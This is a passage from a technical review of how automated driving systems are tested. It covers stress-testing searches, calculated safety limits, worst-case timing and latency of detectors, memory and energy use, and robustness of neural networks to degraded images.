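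The changes are small enough to be physically possible, but Ul Haq and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting scenarios may still be unlikely. For instance, a vehicle in front that wanders out of its lane and back might have an incapacitated driver. Engineers deciding which failures to fix first also need to know how likely each one is.

### Looking for the most likely failure

A search can make almost any car crash if another vehicle may swerve into its path at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. The engineer first needs a probability model of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or a pedestrian's changes of pace. If the disturbances at successive steps are *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on, the search tries to maximize

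*p*(*x*₀) × *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × …

on condition that the run ends in a failure. Each *p* is the probability of a disturbance given the state of the scene at that moment. Suppose that a pedestrian ends up in front of the car either after one stumble with a probability of 0.01 or after three hesitations with a probability of 0.1 each. The stumble is ten times as likely, because 0.1³ is only 0.001.

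The method turns this goal into rewards for a reinforcement-learning program:

- At each step before the end, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.
- If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses points equal to the distance by which the collision was missed.

Adding the log probabilities of the events in a run gives the log probability of the whole run, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most likely one. The stumble lowers the total by 4.6 points, and the three hesitations lower it by 6.9. The bonus for failure must be large enough that any failure scores higher than a likely near miss.

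In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X takes its advice from tables that engineers calculated by optimization (*Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2020), so it contains no neural network. But the team received it as a compiled program whose internal state they could not inspect, and a carmaker may receive a trained network from a supplier in much the same form.

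The team controlled the simulator only through its random seeds, the numbers that determine which random values it produces. Repeating the same seeds recreates the same flight, so the search can return to any earlier moment and try a different continuation. It builds a tree of these choices. At each point *s* in the tree, it picks the seed *x* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *x*) + *c* √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *x*))

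where *Q* is the average reward that followed this choice, *N*(*s*) the number of visits to the point, *N*(*s*, *x*) the number of times the search chose *x* there, and *c* a constant. The second term favours choices that the search has rarely tried. At the same point, a seed tried twice gets five times the bonus of one tried 50 times. When the search reaches a new point, it finishes the flight with random seeds and uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.

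This replay requires a simulator that gives the same result for the same seeds, which some driving simulators do not.

Lee and colleagues looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Using 2,000 simulated flights per encounter, they found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Using 1,000 per encounter, they found them in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The team also chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

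In one near collision, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and instructions to keep the same vertical speed, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

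The ranking of failures is only as accurate as the probability model. Some near collisions followed a sudden, aggressive manoeuvre. The team considered such manoeuvres even rarer in reality than in the model, because pilots receive early warnings about nearby traffic that the simulator left out. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to autonomous driving and large language models.

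### When random tests do nearly as well

Random simulation found no near collisions between aircraft, but it found pedestrian collisions with Transfuser in 16 of 30 searches, more than MOSA or FITEST did. Much of the difference between the aircraft and driving results is probably due to how common the failures are. Running 48 random tests gives a 91% chance of finding at least one failure if one test in 20 fails, but less than a 5% chance if one in 1,000 fails.

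An engineer can therefore begin with a few dozen random tests. If several fail, it makes sense to examine those failures before setting up a more complicated search. If none fail, the results can still be used to train a surrogate. Engineers also need to compare search methods separately for each requirement. In the MORLOT experiment, random search did well on pedestrian collisions and late arrivals but never caused a collision with a vehicle.

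Search time also affects how the methods compare. MOSA and FITEST might outperform random search if they ran for many more generations, and Ul Haq and colleagues expect SAMOTA's advantage to shrink in that case. Results from a two-hour search on one computer may therefore not apply to an engineer with hundreds of computers.

### Calculating the hardest scenario that a car can handle

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a conflict in testing with dangerous scenarios. Tests should push a system to its limits, but they should not fail it for a crash it could not have avoided. CCTest deals with this by calculating the limit.

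Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, describe the calculation for a car that has to give way at a crossing. Another vehicle approaches from the side at the speed limit, and a stationary vehicle blocks the road beyond the crossing. The calculation uses three functions of the tested car:

- *B*(*v*) is the distance it needs to stop from speed *v*.
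- *AT*(*v*, *x*) is the time it needs to cover distance *x* while accelerating from speed *v*.
- *AV*(*v*, *x*) is the speed it reaches by then.

If the car is travelling at speed *v* at a distance *x* from the crossing, it can stop safely if *B*(*v*) ≤ *x*. To drive across a crossing of length *c* instead, it must meet two conditions:

speed limit × *AT*(*v*, *x* + *c*) ≤ distance of the approaching vehicle

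*B*(*AV*(*v*, *x* + *c*)) ≤ distance of the stationary vehicle beyond the crossing

The hardest manageable test sets both distances to the smallest values that meet these conditions. Suppose the car is travelling at 5 m/s, 10 m before a crossing 20 m long, and accelerates at 2 m/s². It clears the crossing after 3.5 seconds, when it is travelling at 12 m/s. If the approaching vehicle is travelling at a speed limit of 50 km/h, it must start at least 49 m away. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it clears the crossing, the stationary vehicle must be at least 9 m beyond the crossing.

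When the approaching vehicle is 55 m away, the car can either cross or wait. At 45 m, waiting is the only safe choice, and the car can easily stop in time. CCTest varies the distances in small steps around the calculated limit, then narrows down where the car switches from waiting to crossing. The number of tests therefore depends on the range and step size the engineer chooses, and there is no fixed time budget.

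Li and colleagues used CARLA to test four end-to-end systems, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. They found safety problems in all four, and recorded accidents, traffic violations, unintended changes of route and departures from the road. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) had already applied CCTest to four systems built from separate modules. It attributes their accidents mainly to the systems overestimating what the car could do when it switched from approaching cautiously to crossing.

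End-to-end systems have no written braking or acceleration functions, so the researchers measured them. For braking, they drove each system towards an obstacle and moved the obstacle farther away until the car stopped in time. A system that brakes late or weakly therefore gets a longer braking distance *B*(*v*) and more room, which makes the tests lenient in one respect. An engineer could prevent this by basing the braking distance on the car's physical limits. The four systems also drove at no more than 4 to 6.5 m/s, and Li and colleagues warn that such low speeds can hide defects.

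### Avoidable and unavoidable crashes

Li and colleagues compared CCTest with the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems. The Leaderboard score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each incident, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A system that completes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, whether or not it could have stopped.

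In one Leaderboard test, a pedestrian starts to cross the road 12 m or slightly more ahead of the car. The car in the running example, travelling at 50 km/h, needs 16.2 m to stop. With the same brakes and delay, a car travelling at Transfuser's top speed of 4 m/s would stop in 2.2 m. A test designer therefore cannot label a crash in this test avoidable or unavoidable without knowing the car's speed and abilities.

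In the running example, an engineer can sort collisions with a pedestrian standing in the lane by the distance at which the pedestrian became visible.

| Distance | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Less than 12.1 m | Braking could not prevent the collision, even without a delay |
| 12.1 to 16.2 m | Only a response faster than 0.3 seconds could prevent it |
| More than 16.2 m | The car should have stopped |

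These limits apply to a dry road and leave out steering. They also depend on when the calculation begins. If a parked van hid the pedestrian, a careful driver might have slowed down before passing it, so the collision may have been avoidable earlier. Even when a collision is unavoidable, a test can measure how much speed the car lost before impact.

Ul Haq and colleagues describe a different method, which Calò and colleagues used on a driving system with adjustable settings. They first searched for a collision and then for settings that would prevent it. Finding such settings shows that the collision was avoidable, but a failed search doesn't show that it was unavoidable, because settings they did not try might have prevented it.

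### Distinct failures and duplicates

Because searches often find the same defect many times, the number of failing tests says little about the number of defects.

Lee and colleagues' results show how much the counting method matters. In a second set of experiments, they ran ACAS X and the older system, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They examined 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten highest-scoring flights from each.

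| System that failed | Near collisions | Starting situations that led to them |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X only | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS only | 39 | 22 |

TCAS had 39% more near collisions than ACAS X, but more than twice as many starting situations led to a near collision with TCAS. Neither count measures the number of underlying causes, so the researchers also grouped near collisions by hand according to what the aircraft did and what advice the systems gave.

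*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, which decides how the car should move once other components have detected its surroundings. The planner's code defines a set of traffic situations, such as following a lane or turning at traffic lights, and the researchers extracted 80 possible transitions between them. They combined the transitions they could simulate with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles, then used a search to vary that behaviour. A test failed if the car collided, got stuck or did not complete its journey.

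The search ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, or about 2.5%. Kim and colleagues used the planner's internal messages and the simulator's records to group these into 156 distinct cases, then manually grouped the cases into 15 root causes. *SafePlanner* also produced more critical scenarios than the two baseline methods in the same time.

They then checked part of their sorting by patching four of the 15 causes, and the problems disappeared without apparent side effects. If two failures disappear after the same small patch, they probably had the same cause.

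This check is harder to apply to a neural network because retraining may change its behaviour in many situations at once, so failures that disappear after retraining are weaker evidence of a shared cause. An engineer can begin by replacing the network's detections with the true positions of objects, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did for the small car's planner. If the collision no longer occurs, a detection error probably caused it.

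An engineer can then change one condition at a time. If a collision occurs with low sun but not with high sun, glare probably contributed. The engineer can also test conditions that lie between two known failures. If the car fails at every intermediate point, the two failures probably belong to the same region of failing conditions. If it passes at most of them, the failures may be different defects. If the simulator is flaky, each of these tests needs several runs.

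### Scenarios from generative models

Generative models, which learn from many examples to produce new text, images or video, can supply scenarios that nobody programmed in detail. Language models can write these scenarios as text. *AutoMT*, for example, used them to turn traffic rules into changes to a recorded drive. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods that also generate images or video.

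SafeMVDrive, by Zhou and colleagues, uses a model that interprets both images and text to pick the most dangerous vehicle in a scene. Another model generates a path that leads this vehicle to a collision or near collision, and the method then turns the result into video from several cameras. CADiffusion, by Zheng and colleagues, edits part of a road image to match a text description while preserving the road's geometry, to test whether a system still detects the lane.

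*Driving in Corner Case*, by Geng and colleagues, presents a method that generates images in a loop with the driving system. The system first drives through ordinary traffic. The method then picks dangerous but plausible paths for the surrounding vehicles, generates matching images and tests the system again.

A finished video, like a stored image, doesn't change in response to what the car does, so it can show that the network missed a pedestrian, but not whether the car would have stopped in time after detecting the person a moment later.

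Generated images also make the test oracle less reliable. Unlike a conventional simulator, a generative model may draw a pedestrian in slightly the wrong place or leave one out. The oracle would then record a missed detection even if the network's output matches the image. Engineers should check a sample of the images behind reported failures.

### What practitioners thought of the research

Song and colleagues asked staff at an unnamed, established carmaker about their main difficulties in testing automated driving. The staff proposed 12 questions, and five practitioners rated them. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5 each, were how an end-to-end design affects testing and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. The researchers then selected 17 relevant papers, of which 16 covered generating critical scenarios and only one dealt with completeness.

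They presented a summary of each paper to 21 practitioners. The table lists the practitioners' approvals and doubts for 12 of the papers. A dash means the review records no comment of that kind.

| Method | Approval | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CCTest | Highly valuable; differences between systems are clearest near the safety limit | – |
| Genetic search that temporarily fixes less important parameters | Highly useful for a growing collection of scenarios | – |
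| Search guided by a grammar of valid scenarios | Promising | Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that staff cannot freely alter |
| Sampling of rare failures | The company already uses similar techniques | Too many parameters to search |
| MORLOT | – | Scenarios are hard to interpret and may be unrealistic |
| Surrounding vehicles trained to create danger together | Highly relevant to tests in which traffic reacts to the car | – |
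| *Driving in Corner Case* | Interest in generated images, and in extending them to lidar | Too many stages |
| SafeMVDrive | Promising | Needs considerable engineering to fit existing tools |
| Misleading patterns on a pedestrian's clothes | Highly relevant; clothing colours have caused missed pedestrians in practice | – |
| Altered pixels across a video | – | Real cameras may never produce such images |
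| Search for traffic deadlocks | May matter in large groups of automated vehicles | Less urgent than collisions |
| Scenario coverage based on real driving data | Highly relevant | Nobody knows what coverage to aim for or how much is achievable |

Practitioners considered most of the methods relevant and generally preferred those that used real driving data or restricted the search to plausible behaviour. Their doubts about realism help explain why MORLOT received no recorded praise despite finding many more violations than the methods compared with it. CCTest tests only a few types of traffic conflict, but an engineer can explain why each test is fair.

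They worried about the number of parameters even in simple scenarios, and found it unclear which parameters the studies had included and how the searches handled so many. They also wanted a common framework for comparing methods. The published experiments use different driving systems, time limits and definitions of failure, so we cannot tell which search is better by comparing 520 hazardous behaviours in Apollo with 18 near collisions between aircraft.

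These judgements come from practitioners at one company, who responded to summaries of the methods without trying them on their own cars. The judgements are better evidence of what would make a team adopt a method than of how many defects it would find.

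## Testing timing, memory and energy use

Rearranging the formula for stopping distance gives the longest delay that a car can afford before it starts to brake:

longest delay = (*d* − *v*² / (2*a*)) / *v*

where *d* is the distance to the pedestrian, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h, the car in the running example needs 12.1 m for braking, which leaves 7.9 m of the 20 m. It covers those 7.9 m in 0.57 seconds.

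| Delay | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 16.2 m | Stops 3.8 m short |
| 0.5 s | 19.0 m | Stops 1.0 m short |
| 0.6 s | 20.4 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h |
| 0.8 s | 23.2 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h |

If the delay is 0.3 seconds in nine runs out of ten and 0.6 seconds in the tenth, the average is 0.33 seconds. That is well within the limit, yet the car hits the pedestrian in one run out of ten. An engineer therefore needs to know the longest delay, or at least a reliable upper bound on it.

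### Bounding the running time from both sides

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest time it can take on particular hardware. Engineers can rarely measure it directly, because they do not know which input and which initial state of the processor produce it. In *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues describe two ways to approach the problem.

Static analysis calculates an upper bound on the worst-case execution time without running the program. A tool works out the possible paths through the code and the maximum number of times each loop can repeat. It then uses a model of the processor to calculate how long each stretch of instructions can take, and finds the path with the longest total time. Where information is missing, the tool has to allow for every possibility, so its result is usually higher than the true worst case.

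To estimate a program's worst-case running time by measurement, an engineer runs it many times and records the longest time. This estimate is usually too low because the tests may have missed the slowest input. Wilhelm and colleagues describe this as the common method in most of industry. Engineers often add a safety margin such as 20%, but they seldom have evidence that the margin is large enough.

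Suppose the longest measured time for the brake controller is 21 ms and static analysis gives an upper bound of 28 ms. The controller meets a 30 ms limit and breaks a 20 ms limit. We don't know whether it meets a 25 ms limit until someone finds an input that takes longer than 25 ms or refines the analysis to bring the bound down to 25 ms or less. Wegener and Mueller (2001), in *A comparison of static analysis and evolutionary testing*, tried both methods on real programs and concluded that the methods complement each other in this way.

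The gap between the bound and the measured time depends heavily on the processor. Many processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory, and lose time when the data they need is not there (a cache miss). Wilhelm and colleagues list published overestimates of 20–30% in 1995, 15% in 2002 and 30–50% in 2005. The tools had improved, but the delay from a cache miss had grown from 4 processor cycles to between 60 and 200. On processors without a cache, the bounds were mostly 5–15% above the measured times.

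A tool cannot just assume the slower case at every step. On one Motorola processor, finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole program slower, because the processor used the time saved to fetch more instructions based on a wrong guess, which pushed useful ones out of the cache. Most of the tools in the survey assumed that nothing interrupts the program, and all of them covered only single processors.

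### Searching for the slowest input

A genetic algorithm can search for slow inputs by using running time as its fitness function. Pohlheim and Wegener, in *Testing the Temporal Behavior of Real-Time Software Modules using Extended Evolutionary Algorithms*, tried this on six modules of a motor control system. They ran the modules on the processor intended for the vehicles and compared the results with the developers' systematic tests.

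| Module | Longest time, search | Longest time, developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| zr2 | 69.6 µs | 67.2 µs | 4% |
| t1 | 120.8 µs | 108.4 µs | 11% |
| mc1 | 112.0 µs | 108.4 µs | 3% |
| mr1 | 68.8 µs | 64.0 µs | 8% |
| k1 | 59.6 µs | 57.6 µs | 3% |
| zk1 | 58.4 µs | 54.0 µs | 8% |

The search found a slower input for every module, although it had no access to the code. A 20% margin on the developers' times would have covered all six results, but the true worst-case times may be longer.

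Afzal and colleagues found similar results in most of the 15 execution-time studies in their review. In a study of six time-critical engine-control tasks, Wegener and colleagues' genetic algorithm outperformed both random search and the developers' tests. Puschner and Nossal compared a genetic algorithm with static analysis on seven programs, and the longest time the search found equalled the static bound several times. When the two match, they give the exact worst-case execution time, because the true value cannot be below the measurement or above the bound.

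*An evaluation of dynamic, optimisation-based worst-case execution time analysis* (Groß, 2003) compared test methods on 15 example programs. Random testing reached only about 85% of the execution times that the optimisation-based search found. However, an experienced tester who read the source code did better than the automatic methods on four programs.

Afzal and colleagues trace such failures to properties of the code, including deep nesting, large inputs and paths that only a few inputs can reach. Suppose a slow error routine runs only when a sensor value equals one number out of 65,536. All other values take the same time and get the same score, so the search has nothing to guide it towards that number, though a person could find it by reading the code. Groß built a model that used measurements of the code to predict, with 90% accuracy, whether a search would succeed. Tlili and colleagues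 started the search with tests that already covered much of the code, and it found longer execution times in fewer generations for almost all their programs.

The slowest input for one program may not cause the longest delay in a complete system, where programs wait for one another. Briand and colleagues therefore searched for the arrival times of events that would delay a chosen task the most. They took each task's execution time as given, so they could look for missed deadlines before the system was built.

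### Networks that do the same work for every image

Many neural networks perform the same operations for every image, so a search for images that slow them down is likely to find little. *TrackFlood* (2026) studies detectors of this kind. Their running time stayed within 1% of normal even on images designed to overload the system, according to a survey of such inputs (Gu, Gao and colleagues, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, 2026).

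Gu and colleagues point out that memory access, caches and competition from other programs can change a network's running time even when the number of operations is fixed. A tester should therefore vary the processor load more than the image content, by running the network alongside all the other programs that will share the chip in the car.

Static analysis is difficult here because much of the necessary information is missing. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) explain that common machine-learning software assigns calculations to parts of the chip while it is running, and provides little information about those assignments. They consider this unacceptable for highly critical aircraft systems, and instead fix the memory allocation and the order of operations in advance, as is expected of conventional software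 in aviation.

### Networks that take longer on some images

Adaptive networks save time by doing less work on easy images. Some skip layers, and others exit early, stopping as soon as an intermediate result looks certain enough. In *DeepPerform*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured several such networks on ordinary test images. For RaNet, the slowest image took about 14 times as long as the average on a conventional processor and 16 times as long on a graphics processor. For SkipNet, the figures were only 1.2 and 1.5.

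RaNet's most demanding image needed only 4.5 times the average number of operations, so the extra operations alone do not explain the slowest times. The hardware or the measurement probably contributed, so a tester should time the slowest images again before concluding that their content caused the delay.

Many detectors also have a filtering step whose running time depends on the scene. The network proposes many boxes, often several around the same person. The filter keeps the box with the highest score, removes others that overlap it strongly, and repeats with the remaining boxes. If few boxes overlap, it has to compare almost every pair, which takes about 5,000 comparisons for 101 boxes and about 180 million for 19,000 boxes.

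Gu and colleagues report an attack called Groundswell that increased the number of boxes by roughly this much. The total time per image rose from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, a much smaller increase than expected from the number of comparisons, and the detector lost 82% of its original detections. A weaker version of the attack kept 64% of the original detections but took only 24.0 ms, within the 30 ms limit that Groundswell's developers had adopted.

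Monteuuis and colleagues re-examined four published attacks of this type and doubted their practical importance. The attacks did not transfer to other versions or sizes of the detector. When the filter ran on a graphics processor, the attacks could not produce enough boxes to exceed time limits of 100 to 500 ms. On a conventional processor, the result depended on how many boxes the detector could pass to the filter. YOLOv5 passes up to 25,000, enough to reach a two-second threshold, while YOLOv8 passes up to 8,000 and stayed under half a second.

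Such a cap lets an engineer test the filter without searching for images. The engineer can feed it the maximum number of boxes, arranged so that none overlap, and time it on the car's processor. The cap has to apply to the boxes going into the filter. A limit on the filter's output reduces the work of the next program, but the filter may already have made all its comparisons.

### Generating slow and energy-hungry images

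Running time is a poor score for a search over images because it varies from run to run, so each image must be measured several times. Some early studies of conventional software had the same problem and counted processor cycles instead of microseconds. Chen and colleagues count the arithmetic operations a network performs, which do not depend on the hardware.

Across five combinations of network and image collection, the correlation between the number of operations and running time ranged from 0.48 to 0.99. The count is therefore an excellent substitute for measured running time on some networks and a rough one on others. The slowest images found by a search still need to be timed on the real chip.

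The method trains a second neural network, the generator, to make small changes to an image that cause the tested network to perform more operations. Training takes time, but the trained generator needs only 6 to 10 ms per image. The generated images increased the number of operations by up to 552%.

Random changes to images can raise energy use, even without a deliberate search for inputs that do so. Chen and colleagues ran the networks on a phone with enough charge to process 10,000 ordinary images. After they added random changes to the images, the same charge lasted for only 3,576 to 6,332 images, depending on the network, so each image took about 1.6 to 2.8 times as much energy. A drone that relied on such a network to detect obstacles could run out of power during a flight.

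Adaptive networks are the most vulnerable to this problem. Other networks can be affected too on chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, because an unusual image may produce fewer zeros. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which this effect raised energy use by at most about 3% in the image classifiers tested. The study could not reproduce larger increases reported earlier.

The measuring tools also limit what a test can show. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning*, read the power of a graphics processor once a second, which is too slow to measure the energy used to process a single image. An engineer can instead process the same image repeatedly for a minute and divide the total energy by the number of images. If the chip draws 20 W and processes 1,800 images in that time, each image uses 20 × 60 / 1,800 = 0.67 joules.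 Wang and colleagues studied training, not finished networks, but their finding that energy use became more sensitive to changes in the settings when several models ran at once is a reason to measure energy under full load too.

### Memory that fills up

Memory use is easiest to test in a program that reserves all its memory at the start, because the peak is known in advance. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels takes 6.9 MB at three bytes per pixel, so reserving space for two images takes 13.8 MB, however busy the street is. If the program instead queues every image, and 42 arrive each second while the network can process only 30, the queue grows by 83 MB a second. Each image also waits longer than the one before it, so response times increase too.

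Object trackers, which follow each detected object from image to image, can build up data in the same way. If a tracker accepts up to 300 detections per image and keeps unmatched objects for 30 images, it may hold as many as 9,000 objects. Gu and colleagues' SlowTrack attack raised the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678, and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms. A memory test therefore has to run long enough to show that memory use stops growing, and should include crowded scenes and periods when images arrive faster than the system can process them.

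### When a slow part makes the whole system late

A large slowdown in one component may have little effect on the car. Gu and colleagues give a formula for components that run one after another:

total slowdown = 1 + *f* (*A* − 1)

where *f* is the component's normal share of the total delay and *A* is the factor by which it slows down. The system misses its deadline only if

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *f*

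where *T* is the normal total delay and *D* the longest acceptable delay. In the running example, *T* is 0.3 seconds and *D* is 0.57 seconds. If the box filter normally accounts for 10% of the delay, it has to become about ten times slower before the car hits the pedestrian. If it accounts for half, a factor of 2.8 is enough.

SlowTrack made the tracker 454 times slower on average but the whole camera system only 28 times slower. In *TrackFlood*, changing the images by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 raised total delay by 9% to 47% with a common tracker, and the system met every 33 ms deadline. Changes of up to 32 levels with a different tracker raised the delay more than 13-fold, and the system missed every deadline.

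Limits on the tracker's workload can prevent this, but they may discard detections of real people. Gu and colleagues describe a limit that brought the delay almost back to normal but let through only 42% of one detector's detections in unaltered images. An engineer who adds such a limit has to repeat the detection tests with it in place.

### Measuring from the camera to the brakes

The delay that matters runs from when a pedestrian becomes visible to when the brakes act, and the neural network's running time may be a small part of it. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) took measurements on a full-size automated vehicle that runs Autoware, an open-source driving system. Its programs exchange data through ROS 2, a widely used message-passing system for robots.

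The average delay from perception to decision was 522 ms, of which message passing took 369 ms. An engineer who timed only the other steps would have reported about 150 ms. If the car in the running example had the same average delay, it would have only 50 ms left to cover both the brakes' response time and any delay above the average.

He and Shi replaced the message passing with shared memory, which reduced the average delay to 290 ms. They calculate that this would shorten the emergency stopping distance from 64 km/h by 4.1 m. The network had not changed, so testing it alone would have shown no improvement.

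Waiting also adds to the delay. *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (2024) divides delay into computing time, communication time and idle time, during which data wait inside a program for its next scheduled step. If a program runs every 100 ms, data that arrive just too late wait almost 100 ms. Three such programs in a row could add nearly 300 ms in the worst case, and timing each calculation separately would not reveal this delay.

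The order in which a processor handles its tasks also affects delay. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports tests on a simulated version of Autoware, with a deadline of 100 ms between the lidar data and the collision check. The standard scheduler met the deadline, and a different one cut the longest delay by 63%, to under 25 ms. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes experiments in which variable clock speeds and hyperthreading (two programs sharing a processor core) both lengthened the total delay. A test can therefore give a misleading result if the computer's settings differ from the car's, even when the software is identical.

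Load can increase the longest delay much more than the average. In a test on a small computer, He and Shi sent lidar data through their shared memory, first to one program and then to ten. The average transfer time rose from 0.23 to 0.54 ms, while the longest rose from 0.88 to 9.99 ms. Giving the transfer a higher priority removed most of that increase.

Engineers can record timestamps throughout the system to find where time is lost. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a racing team inserted recording points into ROS 2 itself. The team's software has to work at 75 m/s, a speed at which the car travels 7.5 m during a 0.1-second delay. But software timestamps can miss delays at the start and end of the process. In He and Shi's tests, the clock started when a program published an image, after the camera had captured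 it. An engineer can avoid this on a hardware-in-the-loop rig by making a pedestrian appear on a screen in front of the camera and using one external clock to time both the pedestrian's appearance and the brake signal.

### Probabilistic bounds for graphics processors

When static analysis is impractical, engineers can estimate a running time that the system has only a small, stated probability of exceeding. They often use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They divide the measured times into blocks, take the longest time from each, fit a distribution to these maxima and extend it beyond the slowest run observed.

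The choice of distribution can matter more than the measurements. The usual formula for the probability that a block's maximum exceeds a time *x* is

1 − exp(−(1 + *ξ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*))

where *μ* sets the typical maximum, *σ* the spread and *ξ* the shape of the tail. Suppose that *μ* is 40 ms and *σ* is 2 ms.

| Distribution | Shape *ξ* | Time exceeded in one block in a million |
|---|---|---|
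| Weibull, which has an upper limit | −0.2 | 49 ms |
| Gumbel | 0 (as a limit) | 68 ms |
| Fréchet, which has a long tail | 0.2 | 188 ms |

The three distributions look similar near 40 ms, where most of the data lie, so an engineer needs many blocks to tell them apart. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) warns that allowing only one of them can produce unsafe estimates.

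Small samples can make timing estimates unreliable even for modest targets. *Statistical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Satellite Edge Computing with Latency Guarantees* (2026) fitted a gamma distribution to the running times of neural networks on graphics processors, then used it to choose a clock speed at which the processor should miss its deadline 5% of the time. Fits to small samples underestimated the slow runs, so the chosen speeds were too low and the processor missed significantly more deadlines than planned.

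The standard method also assumes that the block maxima are independent and come from the same conditions. Successive images from a crowded street may all be slow to process, so 10,000 of them provide less information than 10,000 images from separate drives. If every measurement comes from quiet roads, no choice of distribution can account for the extra boxes in a crowd, so the engineer has to include the busiest scenes and the heaviest processor load that the operating conditions allow.

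Testers also need to convert the probability into driving time. At 30 images a second, if one image in a million takes longer than the limit, the system exceeds the limit about once every nine hours. As with missed detections, several late images in a row are more dangerous than one.

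## Testing robustness, faults and fallback behaviour

A delay is only one reason why the car in the running example might hit a pedestrian. Rain may blur the camera image, or a memory error may change one of the network's weights. Robustness tests introduce such disturbances on purpose and check whether the system still works. Engineers generate tests and define failure differently for different kinds of disturbance.

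| Disturbance | How engineers generate tests | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Natural degradation, such as rain, glare or blur | Alter recorded images, or change the weather in a simulator | The network gives a wrong answer for a scene that people still recognise, or the car violates a requirement |
| Unfamiliar objects | Add people or objects that the training data lacks | The car hits the object, or brakes hard for something harmless |
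| Deliberate manipulation | Search for changes that hide, invent or move an object | The car violates a requirement, even if the attacker picks the worst moment |
| Faults in sensors, memory or processors | Corrupt a signal, a stored value or a calculation | The car becomes unsafe, or its software stops and no backup takes over in time |

### Degraded images

Tests of natural degradation take little extra work because a program can add blur, fog or noise to images that engineers have already labelled. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 types of change from the literature and kept 32, dropping those that could make a scene meaningless, such as turning the road upside down. They increased the strength of each change until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just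 before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five steps. The maximum therefore depends on the researchers' own perception and is not directly tied to how thick fog gets on a particular road.

They tested two kinds of network. One labels every part of an image as road, vehicle and so on. Its score is the overlap between its labels and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. The other steers a simulated car and controls its speed. They trained a separate copy of the driving network for each of two simulators. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. Each success rate below for an altered image comes from 50 drives.

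| Change to the image | Labelling overlap | Successful drives, Udacity simulator | Successful drives, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise badly harmed the labelling but hardly affected the driving, whereas snow hardly affected the labelling but badly harmed the driving in one simulator. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the disturbances that harm one network will also harm another. The two networks do different jobs, so these results are not a clean comparison of component tests with system tests. The results for snow and contrast also differ widely between the two simulators.

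Retraining the driving network on altered images from two new roads raised its success rate from 14% to 57% in simulated fog and from 35% to 78% in simulated snow. The rate also rose in clear weather, from 64% to 78%, so the new roads may account for part of the gain.

### Several disturbances at once

A camera may face rain, darkness and a dirty lens at the same time. With three types of change at six levels each, including zero, there are 6³ = 216 combinations to test. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a way to run fewer than half of these tests and predict the results of the rest.

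The tool, TestifAI, gives each combination a robustness score, which is the share of altered images that the network still classifies correctly. If the changes acted independently, the scores would simply multiply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three separate changes would give 0.504 for all three together. Since changes often interact, TestifAI proceeds as follows:

1. Run the unaltered images, the 15 tests with one change and the 75 tests with two.
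2. Stop each test early once its score has settled.
3. Train a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, on the results.
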